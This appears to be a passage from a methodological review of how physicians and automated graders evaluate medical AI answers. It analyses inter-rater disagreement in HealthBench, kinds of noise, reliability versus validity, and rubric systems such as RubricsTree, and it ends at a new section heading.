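A few studies have asked experts to judge models trained with rubrics, with mixed results. Nagar and colleagues' small trained model scored 84.9% on their rubrics, and GPT-5 scored 77.8%. A language model had written the rubrics after seeing what happened later in each patient's hospital stay. Two orthopaedic surgeons strongly preferred the trained model's answers on spine cases, but two family physicians preferred its answers to GPT-5's in only 48.0% of obesity cases (95% confidence interval 41% to 55%).

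The trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5's. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers because missing something could be negligent. The family physicians wanted the conclusion first and objected to ordering tests that would waste resources. Averaging the two groups would suggest a general preference for the trained model, although only the surgeons preferred it. With only two physicians in each group and different cases for each, the study can't separate the effect of specialty from personal taste or the type of case.

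Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, provide more encouraging evidence. They trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. Early runs produced much longer plans, so they strictly limited the length of the final plan. Machine-learning experts then preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of research goals. If the experts were equally likely to mistake either model's plan for the better one, their errors would pull the result towards 50%, and the 70% figure would understate how often the trained model's plan was better. The experts also approved 84% of the rubric items, which the researchers had extracted automatically from published papers.

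This suggests that rubric training can produce improvements that experts recognise, at least when the model can't gain points just by writing more. But the experts in both studies judged only finished models. If they also graded versions saved at regular intervals during training, without knowing the order, the results would show whether their preference stops rising before the grader's score does.

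## Where disagreement between physicians comes from

Differences in strictness explain very little of the disagreement between physicians in HealthBench. Physicians who mark criteria as met about equally often still disagree on particular cases, and in one part of the benchmark they disagreed twice as often when the conversation left out information. Some disagreements reflect firm differences of opinion, while others involve verdicts that the same physician might reverse the next day. HealthBench can't show how common each kind is, because no physician graded the same case twice.

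### Three kinds of noise

"Noise" here means unwanted variation in people's judgments of the same thing. In *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein summarise the book of the same name, which they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Their example is two criminal judges who sentence the same ten defendants. Level noise is the difference between the judges' average sentences. Occasion noise is variation in a single judge's sentences from day to day, for example because she is tired or in a hurry. Pattern noise is disagreement about which defendants deserve the longest sentences. For example, the judge who is more lenient overall may be the harsher one when the victim was vulnerable. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is the largest of the three in many cases.

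All three could occur in HealthBench. One physician might mark 85% of criteria as met where a colleague would mark 70%. Another might be generally lenient but never accept "see a doctor soon" as a referral to urgent care. A third might accept that phrase in the morning and reject it after grading fifty other responses.

Pattern noise and occasion noise look the same in a single round of grading. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 14 studies, defines pattern noise as an interaction between the judge and the case, and divides it into a stable part and an occasional part. Elsewhere the review equates pattern noise with inconsistency within one professional, which is only the occasional part. The difference matters because a physician who rereads a case may correct a slip but will probably repeat a settled opinion.

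In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that an organisation should start to deal with noise by running a "noise audit". People who do the same job judge the same realistic cases, and the organisation measures how much their answers vary, which it can do without knowing the correct answers. Borgohain and Mariathas present their analysis of HealthBench as a noise audit.

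### What the residual contains

In Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model, the physician accounts for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. Neither accounts for the remaining 81.8%.

The 2.4% measures level noise. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of physicians would be within 6.6 points of the average "met" rate on comparable cases. The 15.8% mainly shows that responses meet some requirements more often than others.

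Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but it also includes real differences between responses, because the model has no term for the case. If every pair of physicians agreed on every case, some responses would still tell the patient to go to hospital and others would not, and neither the physician nor the criterion would predict which. The residual would then be about 84%, even without any noise.

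The earlier rough estimate was that about 60 points of the residual are disagreement, and the disagreement rate gives a direct way to check it. When two physicians split, one verdict counts as 1 and the other as 0, and the variance of that pair is 0.5. They split on 22.5% of cases, and 77.0% of all verdicts are "met", so:

variance from disagreement = 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.1125

total variance = 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177

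Disagreement therefore makes up about 63.5% of the total. Differences in leniency account for 2.4 points of this, and the remaining 61 or so are in the residual. The other 21 points of the residual are differences between cases that both physicians recognised.

| Source of variation in the verdicts | Published share | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Some physicians are more lenient | 2.4% | 2.4% |
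| Responses meet some criteria more often than others | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Responses differ on the same criterion, and physicians agree on how | Part of the 81.8% | 21% |
| Physicians disagree about the particular case | Part of the 81.8% | 61% |

The right-hand column is calculated from published totals, and Borgohain and Mariathas do not report it themselves. Counting pairs of physicians instead of cases, or using the total variance from their model, gives 58 to 61 points of disagreement.

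Their main conclusion still holds after the correction, because leniency accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement. They also call the 81.8% strikingly consistent with results from 6,342 medical students, where about 80% of the error variance was at the level of the individual question. That comparison doesn't hold, because about a quarter of the 81.8% is agreement about real differences rather than error.

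Some of the disagreement seems to come from physicians' own standards for particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, the share attributed to the criterion fell by half, or about eight points. If those eight points reflect personal standards, they count as disagreement. The residual would then divide into about 53 points of disagreement and 29 of agreed differences, and the total for disagreement would stay at about 63.5%.

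### Specialty, wording and metadata

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that predict which cases physicians will disagree on, and found only weak predictors. But several of their tests would have missed a moderate effect.

The physicians in the file are anonymous, so the researchers inferred each one's specialty from the topics she graded most often. They found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty. But on average, only about 42% of a physician's cases were in her inferred specialty, and the researchers acknowledge that the test could have missed a real effect.

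A language model was also used to sort the conversations by specialty. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of the 6,011 family medicine cases and 24.1% of the 3,331 emergency medicine cases. No two specialties differed significantly after a strict correction for making 300 comparisons. In a single comparison, though, this 3.3-point gap would be well beyond chance if the cases were independent. There are therefore probably differences between specialties, but they are small.

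The wording of a criterion had a modest effect on disagreement. Three language models labelled the requirements in each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). An increase of one standard deviation in the normative share raised the odds of disagreement by about 22%, enough to move the probability of disagreement in a typical case from 22.5% to about 26%. The models' estimates of how much of the wording was normative ranged from 71% to 91%, and a measure this rough could understate the effect.

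Adding HealthBench's own labels for theme, category and type of quality reduced the residual by only 0.12%, but this is weak evidence about the causes of disagreement. The labels mostly reduced the variance attributed to the criterion, which suggests that each criterion always has the same labels. If so, the model already accounted for the labels through the criterion, and adding them could hardly have changed the residual.

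The researchers then tried to predict disagreement from the full text of each case by converting the conversation, response and criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a disputed case gets a higher predicted risk of disagreement than an undisputed one. The embeddings scored between 0.481 and 0.488, no better than guessing, which scores 0.5. A few simple features, such as length and normative wording, scored 0.58.

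Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement depends on how a particular response interacts with a particular criterion, at a level of clinical reasoning that embeddings don't capture. They may be right, but a fault in the method could also explain why the predictor did no better than guessing. The embedded text included the criterion, and physicians disagreed more often on some criteria than on others, so a working predictor should have done better.

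### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The most useful result concerns two kinds of uncertainty. A separate group of physicians had already labelled some HealthBench conversations by whether information was missing or ambiguous, or whether medicine itself had no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these labels:

| Conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
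|---|---|---|
| Information missing or ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing information could lead physicians to disagree. If someone asks whether a painkiller is safe but doesn't give their age or kidney function, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a frail 80-year-old. They would then judge the same reply differently, even though they might agree about either patient.

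A second set of labels supports the same conclusion. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context, compared with 25.8% where it had enough.

For the result on medical uncertainty, physicians judged whether a response met a criterion. Their agreement on this does not show that they agree about unsettled medical questions. Two physicians may disagree about whether a supplement helps with sleep and still agree that a response should call the evidence mixed. The data are also compatible with a disagreement rate from about 11% to 16%.

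The comparison may cover only a narrow part of HealthBench. Physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases across the three groups, exactly the rate for the hedging theme, so the comparison probably includes only the hedging cases. The analysis also doesn't adjust for which criterion physicians were judging. If conversations with missing information had their own criteria, such as whether the response asks for the missing details, those criteria may be harder to judge. Researchers could check this by removing the missing details from some complete conversations and having physicians apply the same criteria to both versions.

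### Why a doubled rate explains only 3% of the variance

Missing information more than doubles the odds of disagreement, yet Borgohain and Mariathas report that the labels explain only 3.4% of the variance in whether physicians disagree. These figures are compatible because the label only changes the odds. Physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases with missing information, and the label doesn't distinguish those cases from the ones where they disagreed.

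No predictor could explain close to 100% of the variance in whether two physicians disagree. On a case that divides the profession evenly, two randomly chosen physicians still agree half the time, and nothing about the case can predict whether a given pair will. With two physicians per case and a 22.5% disagreement rate, a perfect measure of how contentious each case is would explain at most about 35% of the variance, and only if every case were either unanimous or evenly divided. If every case were equally contentious, the measure would explain none of it.

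The share of splits that better conversations might prevent is a more practical measure. If the split rate for conversations with missing information fell from 28.0% to 13.2%, there would be about 506 fewer splits out of 1,636, a reduction of 31%. This assumes that the missing information causes the extra disagreement. The estimate supports Borgohain and Mariathas's conclusion that most disagreement would remain even with better-designed conversations, but 3.4% greatly understates what such conversations could gain.

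Disagreement rates can also differ substantially between criteria, although Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise that the criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement. At 3.9%, one of their estimates, the rates would have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points across criteria, so one criterion could easily split physicians on 15% of cases and another on 30%.

### Borderline responses

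Disagreement also depends on the quality of the response. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the average share of "met" verdicts. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases where that share was below one half and on 1.9% where it was above 94%. In a curve fitted to all the data, disagreement peaks in the middle. Borgohain and Mariathas take this as confirmation that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagree on borderline ones.

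Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. With two physicians per case, every split produces one "not met" verdict. If 94% of the verdicts on a response are "met", the physicians split on at most 12% of its cases. If half are "met", they could split on anywhere from none to all of them. The same verdicts are used to measure both quality and disagreement, so disagreement would peak in the middle even if physicians found borderline responses no harder to judge.

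To reduce this problem, the researchers recalculated the quality of each response without the case they were predicting. The share of variance that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, so nearly two-thirds of the original effect probably came from including each case in its own predictor. They note that the 3.0% figure still reflects some overlap, because cases from the same conversation share responses.

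The evidence that physicians agree about bad responses is also weaker than the evidence that they agree about good ones. The lowest group combines responses that failed almost everything with responses that met nearly half of their criteria, and its disagreement rate was still 38.5%. A better test would use responses whose quality is known in advance, such as a good answer and copies of it with one, two or three important points removed.

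### Disagreement in clinical practice

Physicians disagree about patients too, so HealthBench's format can't be the only cause of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas give breast pathology as an example. In eight US states, 115 pathologists each diagnosed 60 biopsies, and their diagnoses matched an expert panel's 75.3% of the time. They matched on 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of atypia cases, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

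The 75.3% figure is close to HealthBench's 77.5% agreement only by coincidence. The pathologists chose between four categories, and the researchers compared their answers with a panel's final diagnosis instead of with each other. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but only 4% to 10% of ordinary biopsies, so the overall rate would probably be higher in daily practice. The differences between categories are more informative than the overall rate, because they show that disagreement was concentrated on atypia, a diagnosis that lies between two others. The mechanical explanation for HealthBench's peak doesn't apply here, since the panel set the categories separately.

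The pathologists also had some sense of when they were likely to differ from the panel. They matched it on 81% of the cases they considered easier and 62% of those they considered difficult. HealthBench's physicians gave only "met" or "not met", so no one can check whether they could have flagged the disputed cases.

Missing information may also have affected the pathology results. One pathologist interviewed in CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* objected that the participants saw a single slide without the context of the patient. In ordinary practice they could have examined more slides and ordered further tests.

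Psychiatric diagnosis varies even more. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the DSM-5, its 2013 manual of mental disorders, it ran field trials in which two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately. In *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views, Seemüller gives kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. Kappa for major depression was only 0.28, and *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* says the trials were criticized partly for this.

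HealthBench's kappa of about 0.365 would be near the lower end of these values. The comparison is rough, because kappa depends on how common each diagnosis is. The clinicians also interviewed each patient separately, so a patient may have told one of them something they didn't tell the other. HealthBench's physicians all read the same text, which removes that source of disagreement.

### Why repeat grading is needed

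Suppose 60% of physicians' verdicts on a case are "met". Perhaps 60% of physicians firmly believe that the response meets the criterion and 40% firmly believe that it doesn't. Or perhaps every physician is unsure and would say "met" on six occasions out of ten. Verdicts from different physicians look the same either way, however many physicians take part:

| | Firm opinions | Changeable verdicts |
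|---|---|---|
| Two physicians agree | 52% | 52% |
| One physician agrees with her own earlier verdict | 100% | 52% |

Only intra-rater agreement, which is how often one expert gives the same verdict on the same item twice, can distinguish the two. It also gives a simple estimate:

share of disagreement due to occasion noise = rate of disagreement with oneself / rate of disagreement with others

If HealthBench's physicians reversed 5% of their own verdicts on a second grading, occasion noise would account for 5/22.5, or 22%, of their disagreement. If they reversed 15%, it would account for 67%. These estimates will be too low if the physicians remember their first verdicts.

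No such data exist for HealthBench, but they do for breast pathology, where 49 pathologists diagnosed the same slides twice, at least nine months apart:

| Diagnosis | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with another pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

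A pathologist who had diagnosed atypia was therefore only slightly more likely than a colleague to give the same diagnosis again. By the formula above, occasion noise accounts for roughly 70% to 80% of the disagreement in every category. Some of that may come from lasting changes in pathologists' standards over nine months. Still, these figures don't fit the view that stable differences between people are usually the main source of noise.

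Surgeons' judgments are similarly unstable. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons answered questions about the same 19 test cases twice. On 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed.

Borgohain and Mariathas use the 53% for atypia to suggest that occasion noise makes up 20% to 40% of HealthBench's residual. They don't derive this range, and the pathology data could support a higher one. If occasion noise accounted for 70% to 80% of disagreement in HealthBench too, it would make up more than half of the residual. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because judging a slide under a microscope is very different from checking a paragraph against a written requirement.

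HealthBench contains some evidence of settled differences between physicians, because each physician applied the same criteria to many responses. Differences in leniency account for about 2 of the 63.5 points of disagreement, and personal standards for particular criteria may account for another 8, which together would be about a sixth of the total. The true share could be larger, since a physician may also have firm views about particular drugs or symptoms. It could be smaller if the physicians who seemed strict on a criterion had received worse responses.

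A modest study could estimate how much of the disagreement is occasion noise, the inconsistency in a physician's own verdicts over time. If physicians regraded 1,000 cases after a few months and reversed 15% of their verdicts, the margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points, so occasion noise would account for between 57% and 76% of the disagreement. Researchers could then ask the physicians to discuss the cases on which they disagreed and both had repeated their original verdicts. A physician who changes her verdict when a colleague points out a sentence she overlooked had misread the response, but one who has seen the sentence and still disagrees probably has a different standard. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* used a similar sequence, in which 13 specialists from the UK and Ireland reviewed ten difficult biopsies and then discussed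 them in two online meetings.

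## What low agreement implies about the quality being measured

When two physicians disagree about whether an answer is good, one of them may have misjudged it, or they may have been judging different qualities. Low agreement limits how closely one expert's verdict can reflect the quality an evaluation is meant to measure, but it doesn't show that the evaluation fails to measure that quality. High agreement can also mislead, because evaluators can often raise it by asking a narrower question.

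### Does a score that depends on the rater measure the rater?

A sceptic about expert grading could argue as follows:

1. A score that changes with the rater measures the rater, not the response.
2. Experts' scores change with the rater.
3. Therefore, experts' scores do not measure the quality of the response.

Experts' scores do change with the rater, but averaging several experts' scores reduces this effect. A single HealthBench verdict has a reliability of only about 0.37, but the average of nine would reach about 0.84.

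A score with low agreement among experts can still measure the quality in question, and not only the rater, just as a kitchen scale whose reading drifts by a few grams still measures weight. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, treat differences between examiners as evidence of an upper limit on a test's validity. They think the task is to state how valid a test is rather than to declare it valid or invalid.

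If raters differ only by random error, then by Spearman's formula a score's correlation with the intended quality can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. This limit is 0.61 for one physician's verdict, 0.80 for the average of three and 0.92 for the average of nine. The actual correlation could be much lower, for example if physicians agree on 37% of the variation because they all reward long answers.

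The part of a score that changes with the rater can still carry information about the response. Random error carries none, but raters may also differ because each is accurately judging a different feature of the response. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean physical attacks on others and one who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness could convince the first that it doesn't. "Clinical quality" may be a similar case. If one physician takes it to mean safe advice and another takes it to mean advice the patient will follow, their scores measure two real but different qualities.

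### Four explanations for one disagreement

In the earlier example, the model told a man with a tight chest to see a doctor soon. Two physicians disagree about whether this "Directs the user to urgent care", and there are at least four possible explanations.

One physician may have been careless or unqualified. Perhaps the answer went on to say "call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm", and she stopped reading before that sentence.

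The task may be underspecified. The man didn't give his age or say whether the tightness eases when he rests. The criterion is also ambiguous, because "urgent care" in the United States often means a walk-in clinic for minor problems, but a reader could take it to mean an emergency department. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing or ambiguous information roughly doubled the odds of disagreement in HealthBench, so underspecification probably explains some of the disagreement there.

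The physicians may also weigh several qualities differently. Both might agree that the answer sends the man to a doctor and that "soon" is too vague, but one cares more about the referral and the other about the timing.

Finally, they may hold different values. Suppose both put the chance of a serious heart problem at 3%. Sending the man to hospital is worthwhile if:

chance of a serious problem > N / (N + M)

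where N is the harm of a needless hospital visit and M is the harm of missing a serious problem. A physician who considers a missed problem 99 times as bad as a needless visit would send anyone with a risk above 1%. One who considers it 19 times as bad would send only people with a risk above 5%. They disagree about this man although they agree on every medical fact.

A difference of values is a reasonable explanation for disagreement only if informed colleagues and patients would accept both positions. For example, a physician who wouldn't send the man to hospital until the chance of a heart attack reached 50% would be making a mistake by almost anyone's standards.

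A single pair of verdicts can't show which explanation is right, but further tests could:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or unqualified raters | Have the same physicians judge the case again, and compare them with a more carefully selected group | Many reverse their verdicts, and the selected group agrees more |
| Underspecified task | Add the missing facts and define "urgent care" | Most disagreements disappear |
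| Different weights | Ask separately about where the man should go and how soon | Physicians agree on the parts but still disagree on the whole |
| Different values | Give everyone the same estimate of risk and ask at what risk they would send someone to hospital | The verdicts follow from the stated thresholds and survive discussion |

The right response to low agreement depends on its cause. If raters are careless, evaluators should retrain or replace them, and if the task is unclear, they should rewrite it. If experts weigh several qualities differently, separate scores for each quality are more informative than a total. If experts hold different values, the most accurate result may be the split in their judgments, such as "60% of physicians would accept this answer".

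### When more than one verdict is correct

In language processing, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, and later Barbara Plank, argued that disagreement among labellers can be information about the item, although most research on labelled data treats it as an error to be removed. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) applies a related idea to model graders. It shows that when many items in a task have more than one correct rating, the usual way of checking graders can select the wrong grader.

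Suppose a benchmark has one correct verdict for 70% of its cases, and either verdict is defensible for the other 30%. Grader X is wrong on 5% of the clear cases and gives the majority verdict on half of the contested ones. Grader Y is wrong on 15% of the clear cases but always gives the majority verdict on the contested ones.

| | Score against the majority verdict | Score if either verdict counts on contested cases |
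|---|---|---|
| Grader X | 81.5% | 96.5% |
| Grader Y | 89.5% | 89.5% |

Comparing the graders with the majority rating would favor Y, even though Y makes three times as many real mistakes. In the paper's tests, the grader chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

To use such a method, researchers need to know which cases are contested. They could ask physicians to mark every verdict they consider defensible instead of choosing one. But if a physician marks both verdicts whenever she is unsure, careless reading will look like a real difference of opinion. In CliniCARE-Bench, a test of AI systems on hospital records, Chatrath and colleagues make a finer distinction by allowing two verdicts besides "yes" and "no", one for records that lack the necessary data and one for cases that remain medically ambiguous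 after a full review. HealthBench's physicians had no such options, so they produce the same pair of verdicts whether the conversation is unclear or the profession is divided.

### Must experts agree to be experts?

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement between experts is a necessary condition for expertise. When a question has one correct answer, two people who both know it will give the same answer, so if they disagree, at least one of them doesn't know it.

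Weiss and Shanteau object that agreement doesn't establish expertise, because people may agree on poor answers. This is compatible with Einhorn's claim, since a necessary condition need not be sufficient. The two sides differ more on how to identify an expert when nobody knows the correct answers. Weiss and Shanteau's method, introduced in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), doesn't require a second expert at all. It looks for two things in one person's judgments: discrimination, which means responding differently to different cases, and consistency, which means responding similarly to similar ones. Their index is the ratio:

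CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, and calculating it requires someone to judge each case at least twice. Discrimination is the variance between cases, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated judgments of the same case, both calculated as in an analysis of variance. Suppose a physician rates three answers twice on a ten-point scale and gives them 2 and 3, 5 and 6, and 8 and 9. Her index is 18/0.5, or 36. A physician who gives every answer 5 and 6 has an index of 0, because she doesn't distinguish between them. But a physician who ranks the answers backwards, giving the best 2 and 3 and the worst 8 and 9, also scores 36. Weiss and Shanteau accept this, and describe a high index as necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well.

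*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009), co-written by one of the main critics of consensus, tested both approaches on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve golfers putted towards targets. Rankings by the index correlated with rankings by accuracy at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. Consensus rankings, based on how close each person came to the group's average response, correlated highly with accuracy in both experiments.

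That result may not hold in medicine. The students' arithmetic errors probably went in different directions and largely cancelled out in the average. When physicians share a mistake, the most accurate physician's answer could be the furthest from the average.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied experts' numerical estimates of quantities whose true values later became known. He concluded that how much a panel agreed did not predict how well it performed. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic and golf results, which compare members of one group. Closeness to colleagues may help identify the better judges within a panel even if the panel that agrees most isn't the most accurate. Cooke's finding is more relevant to evaluations. It is a reason not to assume that physicians who agree 90% of the time on one benchmark are better than physicians who agree 77% of the time on another.

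Einhorn's condition also assumes that the experts are answering the same question. The two physicians with different risk thresholds may both be excellent doctors. Their disagreement counts against their expertise only if choosing the threshold is a medical skill, but that choice is at least partly a judgment about which harms matter more.

### Validating a measure without agreement

A measure can become better than the expert judgment it was first checked against. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which was first accepted because its readings roughly matched how hot things felt. People came to trust it over their own sense of heat because different observers got similar readings, and because the readings showed regularities that people could not detect by touch, such as nearly constant melting points. A theory of heat later explained why it worked. Similarly, early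 intelligence tests gained acceptance because their results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but psychologists later stopped treating disagreement with a teacher as proof that the test had failed.

Low agreement between physicians therefore doesn't rule out a good measure of clinical quality. Trust in the measure would have to come from other evidence, as it did with the thermometer. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, examines whether such evidence supports language model benchmarks. It warns that when a benchmark's construct validity is low, a high score can be irrelevant or misleading, and it provides a checklist for benchmark designers.

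Cronbach and Meehl describe several kinds of evidence that an expert-graded evaluation could use. Groups expected to differ should get different scores, so experienced physicians' answers should outscore those of first-year medical students. A deliberate change should have the expected effect, so removing a warning about a drug interaction should lower an answer's score. People who read higher-scoring answers should understand their condition better or seek help sooner when they need it. Low agreement makes these effects harder to detect, but averaging over many cases can compensate.

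If coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of the ability that schoolwork requires. Training a language model on a rubric is a form of coaching, so the same check applies. If the model's rubric scores rise but physicians who haven't seen the rubric find its answers no better, the rubric is probably measuring something other than clinical quality.

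### Raising agreement by measuring less

Evaluators often respond to low agreement by making their criteria more specific. This can improve an evaluation, but validity doesn't always rise with reliability. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this problem the attenuation paradox in 1954, and in a passage quoted in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, she calls reliability "paradoxical" for this reason.

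When the items on a test agree less with one another, the total score can become less reliable but track quality more closely. Suppose the quality of responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a rubric has ten equally difficult criteria. If every criterion separates responses perfectly at 0.5, each response meets either all ten or none. The total score is perfectly reliable, but it can't distinguish a response of 0.6 from one of 0.9, and its correlation with quality is 0.87. Now suppose each response's chance of meeting a criterion equals its quality, so a response of 0.7 has a 70% chance of meeting each one. The reliability of the total falls to 0.83, but its correlation with quality rises to 0.91, because better responses now tend to meet more criteria across the whole range of quality.

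Specialists disputed how much this matters in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation coefficient is the wrong measure for this question. He found that the paradox still occurs with a more suitable measure, but over a smaller range. *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* describes another theorist who accepted the paradox in principle but thought it safer for reliability to be too high than too low.

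The paradox applies directly to a rubric whose criteria nearly duplicate each other. It applies to agreement between raters only by analogy, but evaluators face a similar problem when they replace a broad question with a narrow one. In the words of *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, "We know more and more about less and less."

Suppose the quality of a medical answer has four equally important and unrelated parts: accuracy, safety, clarity and attention to the patient's worries. One rater's broad judgment of the whole has a reliability of 0.40, while narrow criteria have a reliability of 0.90. If raters differ only by random error, the scores correlate with quality as follows:

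| What is rated | Reliability, one rater | Correlation with quality, one rater | Correlation with quality, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer, as one broad judgment | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy only, with narrow criteria | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Three of the four parts, with narrow criteria | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| All four parts, with narrow criteria | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

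Replacing the broad judgment with narrow criteria for accuracy more than doubles the reliability but makes the score a worse measure of quality. Adding raters hardly helps, because the criteria still leave out the other parts of quality. But narrow criteria that cover three of the four parts measure quality as well with one rater as the broad judgment does with three. Narrow criteria are therefore an improvement only if they cover enough of the quality, and agreement doesn't measure how much they cover.

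### What the RubricsTree figures show

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed RubricsTree at Google to evaluate AI systems that answer personal health questions using data such as sleep and heart rate. It has more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, arranged in a tree from broad capabilities to specific checks. Experts led by a physician built the tree while reviewing 4,000 real questions. For each new question, a language model selects the relevant criteria. The researchers compared RubricsTree with an earlier automated method that scores responses against general principles.

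Agreement with a separate panel of six experts was much higher for RubricsTree:

| | General principles | RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, whole responses | 0.291 | 0.876 |
| Kappa, all criteria | 0.431 | 0.787 |
| Kappa, health data | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Kappa, symptoms | 0.540 | 0.724 |
| Kappa, action plans | 0.364 | 0.806 |
| Kappa, explanations | 0.304 | 0.657 |

These figures compare an automated grader with experts, not experts with each other, so they are weak evidence that the narrow criteria made physicians agree more, although that is likely. Even with narrow criteria, agreement was lowest for explanations, where a yes-or-no check probably leaves the most room for interpretation.

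Zhang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that specific criteria remove the ambiguity that confuses a grader asked for a single overall score. But RubricsTree is designed for both experts and models to answer its yes-or-no criteria. If the panel did so here, part of the gain comes from asking both sides a different question. The figures would then show that the grader and the experts answer specific questions alike, but the experts' overall opinion of a response could still differ from its total score. To test this, researchers could ask experts who haven't seen the criteria to choose the better of two responses, then check whether the criteria or the single overall score predicts their choices more often.

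The total also depends on the weight of each criterion. RubricsTree divides the weight equally at every branch, which Zhang and colleagues say avoids the bias of setting weights by hand. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction would therefore count no more than a minor point in the same topic. Equal weights are still a judgment about importance, and experts who agree on every criterion could disagree about that judgment. Agreement figures for the criteria would not show this disagreement.

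A separate test gives better evidence of validity. The researchers deliberately degraded the information behind the responses by giving the system inappropriate instructions or inaccurate user data. RubricsTree gave these responses lower scores in more than 93% of cases, while the older method often missed the problems. This evidence doesn't depend on expert agreement, because the researchers knew which versions were degraded.

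### Specific and general ratings of medical consultations

Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, used both specific and general ratings to compare primary care physicians with AI systems that examine patients by video, including their own system, AI co-clinician, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Ten trainee doctors played the patients in 20 scenarios and rated each consultation immediately afterwards. They used a rubric written for the scenario, with items scored from 0 to 2, and a general questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

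A second actor repeated ten of the scenarios, so the researchers could check whether two raters ranked the physicians and the two AI systems in the same order. They used Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if the rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

| What was rated | Kind of rating | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | Scenario rubric | 0.878 |
| Asking about family history | General | 0.862 |
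| Detecting warning signs | Scenario rubric | 0.713 |
| Communication and counselling | Scenario rubric | 0.609 |
| Triage (how urgently the patient needs care) | Scenario rubric | 0.545 |
| Empathy | General | 0.438 |
| Explaining information clearly | General | 0.144 |
| Addressing the patient's concerns | General | −0.063 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that narrower items tied to observable behaviour were more reproducible than several of the broad ones. Whether raters can observe the behaviour seems to matter more than the item's format. The item on asking about family history was general and used a five-point scale, yet it was nearly as reproducible as the rubric for history taking, because anyone can hear whether the doctor asked. Communication ratings were also far more reproducible when the rubric listed specific things to do than when actors judged whether an explanation was clear.

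The figures reflect both disagreement between raters and real differences between consultations, because the two actors rated separate conversations. An AI system might have explained itself well to one actor and badly to the other. Clarity and attention to concerns also depend partly on the listener, so both actors could have been right when their ratings differed. The actors knew when they were speaking to a human physician, and shared expectations may have raised the agreement. Ten repeated scenarios are also a small sample for estimating any of these values precisely.

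A low tau-b doesn't always mean that raters judged badly. AI co-clinician and the physicians both scored 91.67% for triage. If they really were equally good, accurate raters would not consistently rank one above the other.

Agreement between the actors also doesn't show that they were suitable judges of communication. Shah and colleagues cite a trial of another medical chatbot in which real patients rated its empathy considerably lower than actors had. Two actors could agree perfectly on empathy and still poorly predict how patients would feel.

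### What narrow criteria catch and what they miss

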